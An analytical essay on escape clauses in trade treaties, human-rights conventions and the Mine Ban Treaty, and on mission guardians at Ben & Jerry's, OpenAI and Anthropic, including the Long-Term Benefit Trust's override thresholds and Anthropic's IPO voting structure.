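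The founding of the WTO in 1995 came close to testing whether states use safeguards more when they face less retaliation, because new rules barred retaliation against many safeguards for their first three years. Members imposed only 20 safeguards from 1995 to 2000, or about three a year, compared with about two a year before. They imposed 333 definitive antidumping measures in the first three years alone. Limiting retaliation had little effect on the use of safeguards while members could still turn to antidumping measures, which were easier to use.

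Bown gives several reasons why governments prefer antidumping duties to safeguards. A safeguard normally applies to imports from every country, but an antidumping duty can single out one exporter. A government that imposes a safeguard admits that its industry can't currently compete, whereas one that imposes an antidumping duty blames a foreign firm. Antidumping rules also allow a settlement in which the foreign firm raises its prices. The firm sells less but earns more on each sale, so it has less reason to complain. The WTO's safeguard rules prohibit similar deals.

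Bown argues that a government may prefer a legally doubtful antidumping duty to a safeguard, even if it is certain to face a dispute over the duty. In one dispute, Switzerland complained about Australian duties on coated paper, and Australia settled by ending the duties and refunding what it had collected.

Not all of this is abuse. In later work summarised on the economic research website VoxEU, Bown and Crowley examined American antidumping and safeguard measures across 283 industries and 49 trading partners from 1997 to 2006. The United States was more likely to impose them after a surge of imports, especially in industries where a tariff would do relatively little economic damage. It was less likely to impose them where imports normally fluctuated a lot. Economists would design an emergency clause to work in much the same way, although the antidumping rules themselves concern unfair prices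 rather than emergencies.

Antidumping measures, the easier route, haven't replaced the tariff agreement either. In any given year, between 4 and 6 percent of American imports were already subject to them. But *Antidumping protectionism and globalized economies* reports that countries now use them twice as often as they did in 1995.

### Raising a tariff without asking anyone

Many governments have an even simpler option, which is to raise tariffs that are far below their WTO ceilings. They can do this overnight, without an investigation, proof of injury or compensation. Trade lawyers call the gap between a tariff and its ceiling binding overhang. *Cooperation in Hard Times* (Davis and Pelc 2017) reports that it averages 18 percent across the WTO's membership.

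It therefore seems odd that such a government would ever use antidumping. *Law, politics, and the true cost of protectionism* (Busch and Pelc 2013) sets out the usual explanation. Antidumping and similar trade remedies follow a strict method and are open to legal challenge by other members, so using one signals that the government is departing from free trade only temporarily. Raising a tariff within the ceiling sends no such signal. But the paper also points out that governments often raise tariffs this way. The WTO estimates that members do so about as often as they use trade remedies, so the preference for formal procedures is real but far from universal.

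Most industrialised countries charge tariffs close to their ceilings, so they have no choice but to use trade remedies when they want more protection. Their heavy use of these remedies is therefore weak evidence of what they would prefer. Other governments may prefer trade remedies because hardly anyone reads the paperwork. Davis and Pelc found that democracies were less likely than other countries to make large tariff increases when they had room to, but mostly more likely to open trade-remedy investigations. This fits Baccini and colleagues' argument that democracies prefer protection that voters won't notice.

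Flexibility can also discourage trade even when governments don't use it. In *A Theory of the Design of Flexibility*, Pelc treats unpredictability as a drawback of flexibility that scholars too rarely discuss, and *The Good News* (2016), another chapter of his book, describes this unpredictability as a significant tax on trade. An exporter deciding whether to build a factory has to consider both today's tariff and the one a government could charge next year.

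### Restraint after 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 gave many governments a lawful reason to use escape clauses at the same time. Davis and Pelc cite an estimate that world trade would fall by 7.7 percent if every country raised its tariffs to the permitted ceilings, even before any retaliation. That did not happen. Of the eleven heaviest users of trade remedies, only three applied them to a larger share of their imports in 2009 than before the crisis.

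Davis and Pelc examined whether governments hold back because other countries are in trouble too. They studied 29 users of trade remedies, counting the European Union as one, from 1996 to 2011. For each product and year, they recorded whether the government had opened an investigation that could lead to new duties. They scored each country's economic troubles from 0 to 6, with a point each for a banking crisis, a currency crisis, high inflation, a stock market crash and two kinds of default. Indonesia scored 6 in 1998, and the United States scored 2 in 2008. They then averaged the scores of the rest of the world, giving more weight to bigger economies.

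The table gives the estimated change in the chance of an investigation, in percentage points, compared with a year of no crisis anywhere.

| | Little or no crisis abroad | Severe crisis abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no crisis at home | 0 | +8 |
| Severe crisis at home | +10 | −2 |

A crisis at home makes a government more protectionist, and so does a crisis abroad, because struggling foreign firms dump goods on healthier markets. When both happen together, the effects cancel out instead of adding up. The table's estimates for the most extreme cases are uncertain because few countries have been in them, but the general pattern holds across several statistical methods. The analysis also accounts for changes in imports and exchange rates, so the restraint after 2008 wasn't just a side effect of falling trade.

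Davis and Pelc then looked at tariff increases of 15 percent or more in 43 countries that had room to make them lawfully. Countries again held back more when a crisis was widespread. When Davis and Pelc measured hard times by recessions, however, a country in recession on its own was less likely to make a large increase, though their argument implies the opposite.

They attribute the restraint to self-interest. A government that raises barriers during a shared crisis knows that its partners are under the same pressure and may need little provocation to do the same. It also needs foreign customers more than usual, because its own are spending less. International bodies make this danger easier to see. After 2008, the WTO published a list of new trade measures, and a new watchdog, Global Trade Alert, began tracking them. Members of the US Congress often mentioned the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930,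 which set off a trade war during the Great Depression. These mentions peaked in 1997 and 2009, when many countries were in trouble, but not during the American recession of 2001.

The evidence that governments held back is stronger than the evidence that they did so for fear of imitation. Politicians may mention Smoot-Hawley to justify a decision they have made for other reasons. And because nearly every country belongs to the WTO, Davis and Pelc couldn't establish how much membership contributes to the restraint. Still, fear of imitation is the most plausible explanation for why governments didn't do what the rules plainly allowed.

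### Who suspends human rights in an emergency

Fear of imitation can't explain much of governments' restraint under human-rights treaties, because other states lose very little when a government derogates. Governments that derogate also face no retaliation and pay no compensation, so we might expect them to do it in almost every emergency.

In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss counted notices of derogation from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European and American human-rights conventions. They identified 1,193 cases between 1977 and 2007, each covering one country in one year, in which a member faced an emergency and could have derogated. Governments did so in about a fifth of them.

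Most of the states that did not derogate were not showing restraint, because many governments routinely violate these treaties and see no point in announcing it. Stable democracies and countries whose courts could rule on the government's actions were more likely to derogate than other states, and stable democracies with such courts were the most likely.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues think that these governments use the clause to gain time from voters and judges who might otherwise oppose them. If a government announces that it is suspending freedom of assembly in one violent region for twelve months, courts and voters may accept this for a while because the government has presented the measure as lawful and temporary. But the announcement also lets them check whether the government suspends other rights, extends the ban to other regions or keeps it after the year is up. In 2001, after Britain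 derogated to detain terrorism suspects, the home secretary said his head would be on the block if he got it wrong.

The notices support this account. Stable democracies were more likely than other derogating states to say which rights they were suspending and for how long. Aid and trade from the United States and the European Union had no measurable effect on which states derogated, so foreign pressure doesn't seem to be the main influence. This supports the idea that an audience at home can hold the maker of a promise to it, but only where that audience has some power.

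Voters and courts don't always keep governments from overusing escape clauses. Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and Britain all derogated from human rights treaties for at least five years in a row while they were stable democracies with courts that could review the government. Israel has had a derogation in force since 1991. Hafner-Burton and colleagues explain these cases partly by extreme violence and partly by whom the measures affected, often foreigners or people in remote border regions. If they are right, voters restrain a government least when the people losing their rights can't vote. Britain's derogation after the attacks of September 2001 applied only to foreigners, and judges in the House of Lords, and later at the European Court of Human Rights, found it invalid for that reason.

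A government's use of the clause is also a poor guide to how it behaves afterwards. Neumayer (2013), in *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?*, compared human-rights violations during and outside derogation periods from 1981 to 2008. Autocracies violated more rights while derogating, including rights that the covenant never allows a state to suspend. Democracies showed no statistically significant change. The formal limits therefore seem to have failed in autocracies, where people needed them most.

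The earlier finding about democracies may not hold for every kind of emergency. *Pandemic Pass?*, a study of derogations during COVID-19, notes that the countries that used them don't fit it. Guatemala filed 18 derogations and Peru 17.

### An exception that its user judges

Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception, has almost none of the usual safeguards against abuse. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The member doesn't have to prove injury or pay compensation, and it can keep the measure as long as it likes. The words "which it considers" seem to let the member judge for itself whether a measure qualifies.

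For about seventy years, governments rarely used the national security exception to protect their industries. Pelc wrote in 2016 that they avoided it at all costs, even if that meant being branded in violation of the rules. They probably held back because any government could foresee what would happen if everyone claimed that steel or shoes were a matter of national security.

That restraint did not last long. In 2018 the United States cited national security to impose tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, including on imports from several of its allies. It maintained that no WTO panel could review its judgment about its own security.

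WTO panels have limited how freely members can use the security exception. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first ruling on the exception, a panel held that a member may largely decide for itself what its security requires, but that a panel can decide whether a war or international emergency exists. The measure must also have some plausible connection to that emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly amounted to such an emergency. In 2020 a panel accepted Saudi Arabia's security defence for one measure against a Qatari broadcaster, but not for its failure to prosecute a pirate channel, because that failure had no connection to security. In December 2022 panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that a worldwide glut of the metals was not an emergency in international relations.

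The security exception had the fewest conditions, and it also came to carry the fewest consequences for the state using it. The United States rejected the 2022 rulings and appealed. But it had blocked the appointment of new members to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so the appeal left the rulings without legal force. Calling the tariffs a security measure also weakened its partners' right to respond. China had retaliated on the theory that the metal tariffs were really safeguards, but a panel rejected that theory in 2023 and found the retaliation unlawful.

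The United States went much further in 2025. It raised the steel and aluminium tariffs to 50 percent and imposed security tariffs on cars and copper. President Trump also declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, and used a 1977 emergency-powers law to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The trade deficit was an odd basis for an emergency, since the United States had run one every year since the 1970s.

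The WTO could not stop the emergency tariffs, but the US Supreme Court did in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs. The Court based its ruling on the meaning of the statute, not on whether the emergency was real, and it left the security tariffs on metals and cars in place. The president immediately announced a new import surcharge under a different law, which limits such a surcharge to 150 days unless Congress extends it.

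This history qualifies Pelc's argument about loose exceptions but doesn't overturn it. Governments left the security exception alone for decades, but their restraint depended on what they expected from one another, and a country with a huge market has less to fear from imitation than most. Domestic politics may also have changed. Mosley and Rosendorff (2024), in *A Domestic Political Economy of Package Treaties*, argue that the postwar system combined flexible treaties with compensation at home for people hurt by trade, and that this combination no longer works as well as it did. Stricter wording might not have stopped the United States. Pelc himself doubts that legal design can do much to control behaviour in a real crisis, but he thinks rules can identify a genuine emergency and keep the measures it prompts from continuing into normal times.

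### Design features that the evidence supports

Governments limited their use of escape clauses in several settings where they paid nothing, so the list below omits payment, though it may still help. The evidence for the listed features is uneven.

- A stated trigger, narrow enough for an outsider to say that it hasn't occurred. The phrase "emergency in international relations" is vague, but it still gave panels grounds to reject a glut of steel.
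- Proof that the trigger has occurred. It has to be proof of the right thing. An antidumping investigation also asks whether a foreign firm is selling too cheaply, which has little to do with whether an industry needs temporary relief.
- An outside judge whom the user can't disable. British judges and the US Supreme Court had real effects on their governments. The WTO's panels reasoned carefully about American tariffs and changed nothing, because the losing party had already put the appeal court out of action.
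- A time limit that is hard to renew. Peru's constitution caps a state of emergency at sixty days but allows extensions by a new declaration, and from 1983 to 1992 Peru filed an average of 16.5 derogations a year. The waiting period that Bagwell and Staiger studied is stronger on paper, because it rules out back-to-back use, but their support for it is theoretical.
- Visible use, with an announcement of what the user is suspending and until when. This helps only if the people watching can do something about it. Notices of derogation gave voters and judges in democracies a standard to enforce, but autocracies filed them and then violated more rights.
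- No cheaper route beside it. The safeguard and antidumping counts make this the best-supported feature on the list. Bown concludes that any reform of safeguards has to come with reforms to antidumping and to the settlement of disputes.

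## What happens to commitments that allow no temporary escape?

Governments have abused loose escape clauses, but a promise with no escape clause also has a weakness, because a party under pressure has to keep it in full, break it or leave for good. The treaty against landmines is a useful test of whether rigid commitments fail where flexible ones would survive, since six of its members recently tried to leave. Among companies, the closest cases are those with mission guardians whom investors cannot remove.

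### Five withdrawals and a suspension

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, which prohibits the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines, has an exit clause but no escape clause. Under Article 20(3), quoted in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), a member's withdrawal takes effect six months after it gives notice. But if the member is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. A member can therefore leave easily in peacetime but can neither leave nor suspend the treaty during a war.

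The Mine Ban Treaty came into force in 1999. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, and Ichikawa (2025) pointed out in *Statement by the 22MSP President* that no member had decided to withdraw before. Finland gave notice in July and Poland on 20 August. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025. The mine-clearance charity MAG expected Finland's to take effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. The treaty had 166 members before these withdrawals, according to Abramson (2026) in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

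All five countries gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. In its notice, Poland blames Russia and Belarus for a worse security environment and argues that an enemy could exploit the "military asymmetry" that Poland's restraint creates. Lithuania cites changes in regional security since it joined in 2003 (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025). None of the five was at war. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines once they had left the treaty.

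Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty because it was at war. Its foreign ministry complained that the treaty limited its ability to defend itself against Russia, which had never joined. According to Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*, 299 members of parliament voted in July 2025 to suspend the treaty until Russia's aggression ends. Ukraine then told the United Nations that the suspension ran from 17 July. According to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), the Ukrainian law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. This article is the modern form of *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine of changed circumstances, which Pelc found governments hardly ever invoke openly.

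The legal argument looks weak. Article 62 is for changes that the parties did not foresee, but the drafters of the mine ban foresaw that a member might be at war, since they wrote a rule to keep such a member in the treaty. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the members that formally objected to the suspension, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine's suspension not allowed under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*. At their annual meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, the members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", so they still regard Ukraine as bound by it. They also called on Ukraine to engage further with them.

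### Would an escape clause have kept them in?

Ukraine's case fits the claim that rigid rules get broken. Ukraine had no lawful way to suspend the treaty, so it set its own terms for doing so. An escape clause could have required it to report where it laid mines, clear them after the war and accept an outside check on whether the emergency had ended.

But such a clause would have suspended the ban in wartime, when armies have most reason to lay mines. Mines also stay in the ground after a suspension ends, so a temporary escape works badly for this kind of lasting harm. Many members would probably have thought a treaty with that exception hardly worth having.

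It is harder to see how an escape clause would have kept the other five in the treaty. A clause that applied only in wartime would not have helped countries that wanted to stockpile mines before a war. They could have used a clause that applied whenever a member felt threatened, but their fear of Russia could last for decades, and they would have made and stored mines indefinitely while staying members in name. In its notice, Poland objected to the ban itself and did not mention the lack of a way to suspend it.

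A better argument for a wartime clause is that Article 20 keeps a member from leaving once it is fighting, which gives a country that fears an attack a reason to leave early. A country that gives notice in May is still bound by the treaty if it is invaded in September. If the five had known they could suspend the ban if attacked, one or two might have waited. They would have had no mines ready on the first day of an invasion, though they might have obtained some from a country outside the treaty. The United States, which never joined, announced in late 2024 that it would supply Ukraine with mines that the treaty bans.

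The other 161 members stayed under the same rules, so rigidity alone does not make members leave. But most of them have no hostile neighbour and little use for mines, so their staying is weak evidence. Norway is more informative because it borders Russia and stayed. The episode shows that a ban with no escape clause can lose the members under the most pressure, but not that an escape clause would have held them to any meaningful limits.

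### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Fried and Reiter (2026), two legal scholars at Harvard, make the most developed argument against rigid commitments in companies. They looked for companies that combine profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit, and found three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, investors could not remove the guardians, and both arrangements ended in a public crisis. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but does not identify which. His involvement is a reason to check how well the facts support the paper's account.

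In 2000, the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker known for its progressive politics. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board, on which nine of the eleven directors would choose their own successors and only they could remove one another. The board had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

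For two decades the two sides settled their differences in private. In 2008, according to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected that the closure would devastate the local economy.

Ben & Jerry's broke openly with Unilever on 19 July 2021. Over Unilever's objection, it announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, due to end in 2022, because selling ice cream in the occupied territories was inconsistent with its values. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone had held $111 million of its shares. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion.

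It isn't clear how much of this the directors caused. Unilever had just published disappointing results, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall in its shares attributes the drop to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but the headline of their source gives a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor as the reasons.

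In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The directors had wanted to end those sales but had helped make them permanent. They sued Unilever in July and settled in December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human-rights and humanitarian groups, and to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. The next year it agreed to spend $2 million a year on the almonds or their growers for at least ten years. The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken these promises. Unilever denied the allegation.

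In December 2025, Unilever finished spinning off its ice-cream business as a new company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which disqualified the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. This left only the two company appointees, although Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

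### Five days at OpenAI

The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 was much shorter. OpenAI's nonprofit had a board of six, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The board controlled a for-profit company in which Microsoft held 49 percent. OpenAI had warned investors in that company to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Press reports also described worries about how fast he was commercialising the technology, and a quarrel with the director Helen Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, one of them replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

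On 19 November the board refused to take Altman back and appointed a new interim chief executive. The next day about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. On 22 November the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Of the six original directors, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, later left to start competing companies.

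### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can do too much as well as too little. They accept the usual worry, also raised in the Harvard chapter on amoral drift, that guardians may give in to investors and employees. But nobody can remove guardians, and nobody can reward them for good results, because a goal such as benefiting humanity has no agreed measure. Guardians may therefore take a drastic step that hurts investors and also defeats the mission as they themselves understand it, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". At Ben & Jerry's, the sales in Israel became permanent. At OpenAI, the directors distrusted the chief executive, but he stayed, and most of the directors left, as did some of the researchers most concerned with safety.

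An override may make guardians more moderate. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can dismiss the guardians, so the guardians have a reason not to provoke such a majority. Fried told Gioino he expects that if investors strongly dislike a plan, "the guardians will back off". Lohmann found the same effect in central banking, where an official yields just enough that nobody uses the override.

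Fried and Reiter concede that the override also makes guardians less able to protect the public and more likely to do too little. They write that they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians, whom investors cannot remove, are good or bad for society. Their case for the override is therefore strongest as advice to investors.

To readers who care more about the public, they reply that they doubt most stockholders would dismiss guardians who were acting against a real danger to humanity, and that those who wanted to might fear public criticism or government intervention. This is plausible when the danger is obvious. But guardians matter most when the danger is disputed, and then stockholders with billions at stake have a strong incentive to believe the less alarming forecast. If a guardian backs off in such a case, she avoids a crisis but gives up the protection she was there to provide.

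### How much two failures can show

Three companies are too few to establish that the override explains why one of them avoided a crisis. If two of the three were bound to have a crisis for unrelated reasons, there would still be a one-in-three chance that the company with the override would be the one to escape. Anthropic's arrangement dates only from 2023, and Ben & Jerry's board also looked like a success three years after Unilever bought the company. Fried and Reiter list other possible reasons for Anthropic's calm, including its youth, the people in charge and the more limited powers of its guardians, and say they don't know which is right. They are nevertheless confident that the override makes a crisis much less likely.

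The history of Ben & Jerry's also supports a more favourable reading. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, calls the independent board "surprisingly resilient" and finds that it protected the mission far better than the contractual promises did. She blames the founders' company for selling itself at all, since an owner can shape a business in ways that no board can fully block. She was writing before Magnum removed the directors, which weakens her claim about the board's resilience but strengthens her claim about the owner's influence. Fried and Reiter reply that twenty quiet years do not guarantee future stability, because nobody in 2000 could have guessed what the directors' successors would care about. That is a fair objection to any permanent arrangement, but few corporate arrangements of any kind work for twenty years.

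In both cases, people outside the board decided the outcome. Unilever couldn't dismiss the directors of Ben & Jerry's, but it could transfer the Israeli business without them, and OpenAI's employees could leave. Since both boards lost anyway, it is odd to describe them as too well protected. Fried and Reiter would answer that an override works by discouraging boards from starting such fights, and they doubt that directors who answered to investors would have started either one.

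This answer works better for Ben & Jerry's, where the directors had months to think, than for OpenAI. Directors who thought their mission might justify destroying the company would have worried little about losing their seats. They could also have foreseen an employee revolt, but that risk didn't stop them. Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's present directors to be more careful because engineers could take abandoned projects elsewhere. If so, the threat of departures already serves part of the purpose of an override.

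It is also uncertain whether the guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They clearly did on the Israeli sales at Ben & Jerry's, though they also won Palestinian farmers a promise worth at least $20 million over ten years. At OpenAI, the researchers who left may have continued to work on safety elsewhere, and nobody knows what they would have achieved by staying. Fried and Reiter claim only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe, and they admit that the directors may have had other motives for dismissing Altman.

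Part of their own evidence suggests a different remedy. They argue that the boycott broke a requirement to be nonpartisan and fell outside the social mission in the merger documents, which concerned matters such as sustainability and farming. If they are right, the directors exceeded their powers, and a quick ruling from a court or arbitrator could have stopped them without weakening their legitimate authority. In a later dispute over which charities should receive the settlement money, an arbitrator did rule that Unilever had reasonably refused the chair's choices. An arbitrator would have helped less at OpenAI, where the directors clearly had the power to dismiss the chief executive.

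None of the three companies had an escape clause that would temporarily suspend one of the guardians' powers, so their histories cannot show how one would have worked. At Ben & Jerry's, such a clause might have let Unilever extend the Israeli licence for a year while the two sides negotiated. At OpenAI, a rule delaying any dismissal of the chief executive for thirty days might have prevented the panic, but it would also have given Altman and Microsoft a month to organise against the board.

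### Will companies install guardians at all?

Guardians without an override may protect the public better, but only at companies that agree to have them. Fried and Reiter predict that after the two crises, few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. In a summary of their paper, they say they expect any company that does install guardians to copy Anthropic's override. Fried was more pessimistic when he spoke to Gioino. He thought even Anthropic's structure might be used again only if it worked for 10 or 15 years. Neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies guardians.

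The prediction may well be right, but the two crises can't be the main reason, because founders and investors apparently had little interest in guardians even before they happened. Fried and Reiter know of no company that deliberately copied Ben & Jerry's between 2000 and 2021, when its arrangement seemed to be working. OpenAI ended up with similar guardians because it began as a nonprofit and later needed investors.

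Anthropic is therefore the only company since Ben & Jerry's to deliberately choose such guardians, and it included a way to override them. This fits the idea that flexibility attracts participants, but it is only one case, and Anthropic's founders might have accepted guardians on stricter terms.

The number of companies with guardians matters a great deal, because competitors can take over any business that a company with guardians gives up. If one company's guardians block a dangerous but profitable product and nine rivals are free to sell it, the public gains little. Fried and Reiter conclude that regulators should not rely on most companies to install guardians voluntarily, especially guardians whom investors cannot dismiss.

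## Who can change the governing documents of Anthropic and OpenAI?

Fried and Reiter expect Anthropic's guardians to act moderately because a large enough majority of stockholders can remove them. Which stockholders the guardians must avoid displeasing depends on how large that majority must be and who holds the votes. The required majority has risen since 2023, and Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave its founders more than half of the general vote.

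### The trust's original rules

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They hold a special Class T stock, which at first let them choose one of the company's five directors, then two, then three. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They receive advance notice of some major decisions and can ask for any information they reasonably need, but the company can refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

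The trust's founding documents allow three ways to change its powers. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors can also agree on one, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect most of the board. After that, the two groups would no longer be independent of each other and could otherwise enlarge the trust's powers without asking the investors. Finally, the override lets a supermajority of stockholders make a change without the trustees.

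The override becomes harder to use as time passes. Morley and colleagues explain that the company will have learned more about the arrangement over time, and that commitment will matter more as its technology becomes more powerful. Some treaties do the opposite and forbid withdrawal in the first few years. Anthropic treated its trust as an experiment, so it made sense to make the trust easier to correct in its early years. But this also gave investors and founders who disliked the trust a reason to act early.

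### How many votes the override needed

Anthropic did not at first publish the size of the supermajority. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 and set out the figures in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could change the trust's stock by winning either a single vote of all voting stock except the trust's own shares, or separate votes among the founders, the holders of Series A preferred stock and the holders of other voting preferred stock. Investors usually receive preferred stock in private funding rounds, and the Series A is an early round.

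| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single vote of all voting stock | 75% | 85% |
| Or separate votes: founders' common stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | 75% |

The separate votes can be much easier to win than the single one. Suppose the founders hold 20 of 100 votes, Series A investors 10, other preferred investors 50, and employees and other common stockholders 20. Under the later rules, a single vote needs 85. The separate votes need only 15 from the founders, 5 from the Series A investors and 37.5 from the other preferred investors, or about 58 in all. The employees have no say. Under the earlier rules, just over 40 would have been enough.

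But investors could never win the separate votes without the founders. In the example, they could not win the single vote without them either, because the founders' 20 votes exceed the 15 needed to block it. So even before the listing, founders who held more than 15 percent of the votes and stayed united could have stopped investors from overriding the trust under the later rules.

The charter also required at least three quarters of the directors to approve any change to the provisions on the trust's stock, a requirement that Morley and colleagues' account of the override leaves out. On a board of five, that means four directors. Once the trustees had chosen three of the five, even an override, which did not need the trustees' consent, needed votes from at least two of the directors they had chosen. Stein-Perlman thought this would give the trust a great deal of independence, at least from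 amendments to the charter.

The timing was less favourable to the trust. Anthropic had written that the required supermajorities would increase as the trust's power phased in, but in the charter they rose only once, a year after the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The lower thresholds still applied during that year.

### Why the trust might be powerless

Before he saw the charter, Stein-Perlman had suspected that the trust might have no real power. If stockholders can easily remove the trustees' powers, the trustees are little more than advisers, and nobody outside the company could tell how easy it was. The charter gave the thresholds but did not show who held each kind of stock, or how the company could create or transfer votes. He found nothing alarming in it, which he called "a small positive update".

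His biggest remaining worry was the trust agreement, a separate document he could not obtain. It lets the company and some stockholders enforce the trust, which sounded to him like a straightforward way to subvert it. He may have overstated the danger, since enforcing a trust normally means asking a court to hold trustees to its purpose, a narrower power than replacing them. Still, the threat of a lawsuit could make a trustee cautious.

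The charter also seemed to contradict itself. Stein-Perlman read one passage as preventing Anthropic from disempowering the holder of the Class T stock while that stock existed, and only the trust could decide to convert the stock. That would have left no override. He called this reading "crazy" and set it aside, adding that he lacked the legal background to find a well-hidden loophole.

The trust was slow to use its powers. It was due to choose its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. The charter let the trust fill a majority of the board seats from November 2024. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority, after the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. That was seventeen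 months after the trust could have filled the seats. Kingston's answer to whether the trust really elects a majority is "kinda". The delay might mean that good candidates were scarce, or that the trustees did not want to insist on filling the seats.

Anthropic can amend even its mission. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out that its 2021 charter dedicated the company to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity". The change does not obviously weaken the mission, and few people seem to have noticed it.

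### New votes for the founders

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a new structure before it sold shares to the public. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which relays reports by Reuters and The Information, the plan imitated how the founders of the software company Palantir keep control. The prospectus (Form S-1) that Anthropic filed in October describes five classes of common stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains how the classes divide money and votes.

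| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and founders and investors with ordinary shares | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven founders | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no general vote |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Normally none |
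| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |

The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's offering of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81 billion, the most any company had raised in such a sale. The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at about $97. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the shares and existing stockholders sold the rest, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

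The founders' single share always carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. If 5 billion ordinary votes were eligible, the founders' share would count for about 5.02 billion votes. If Anthropic then issued another billion voting shares, that number would rise to about 6.02 billion. Anthropic's founders therefore will not lose influence as the company raises money, as founders ordinarily do.

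Each of the seven founders has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four can normally decide how it uses the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally split the same way as those of Class A stockholders. Public investors therefore gain influence when the founders are deadlocked, for example if three support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains.

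The founders' control can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share for nothing. Ordinary stockholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but they could not replace those directors all at once. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, says the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms.

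### Who holds the override now?

The founders' majority of the general vote does not by itself let them dismiss the trustees. Libnanews notes that the trust's stock has its own conditions for amendment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and those votes expire when the founders' special share does. If he is right, the power to overrule the trust has moved from stockholders in general to people who work at Anthropic.

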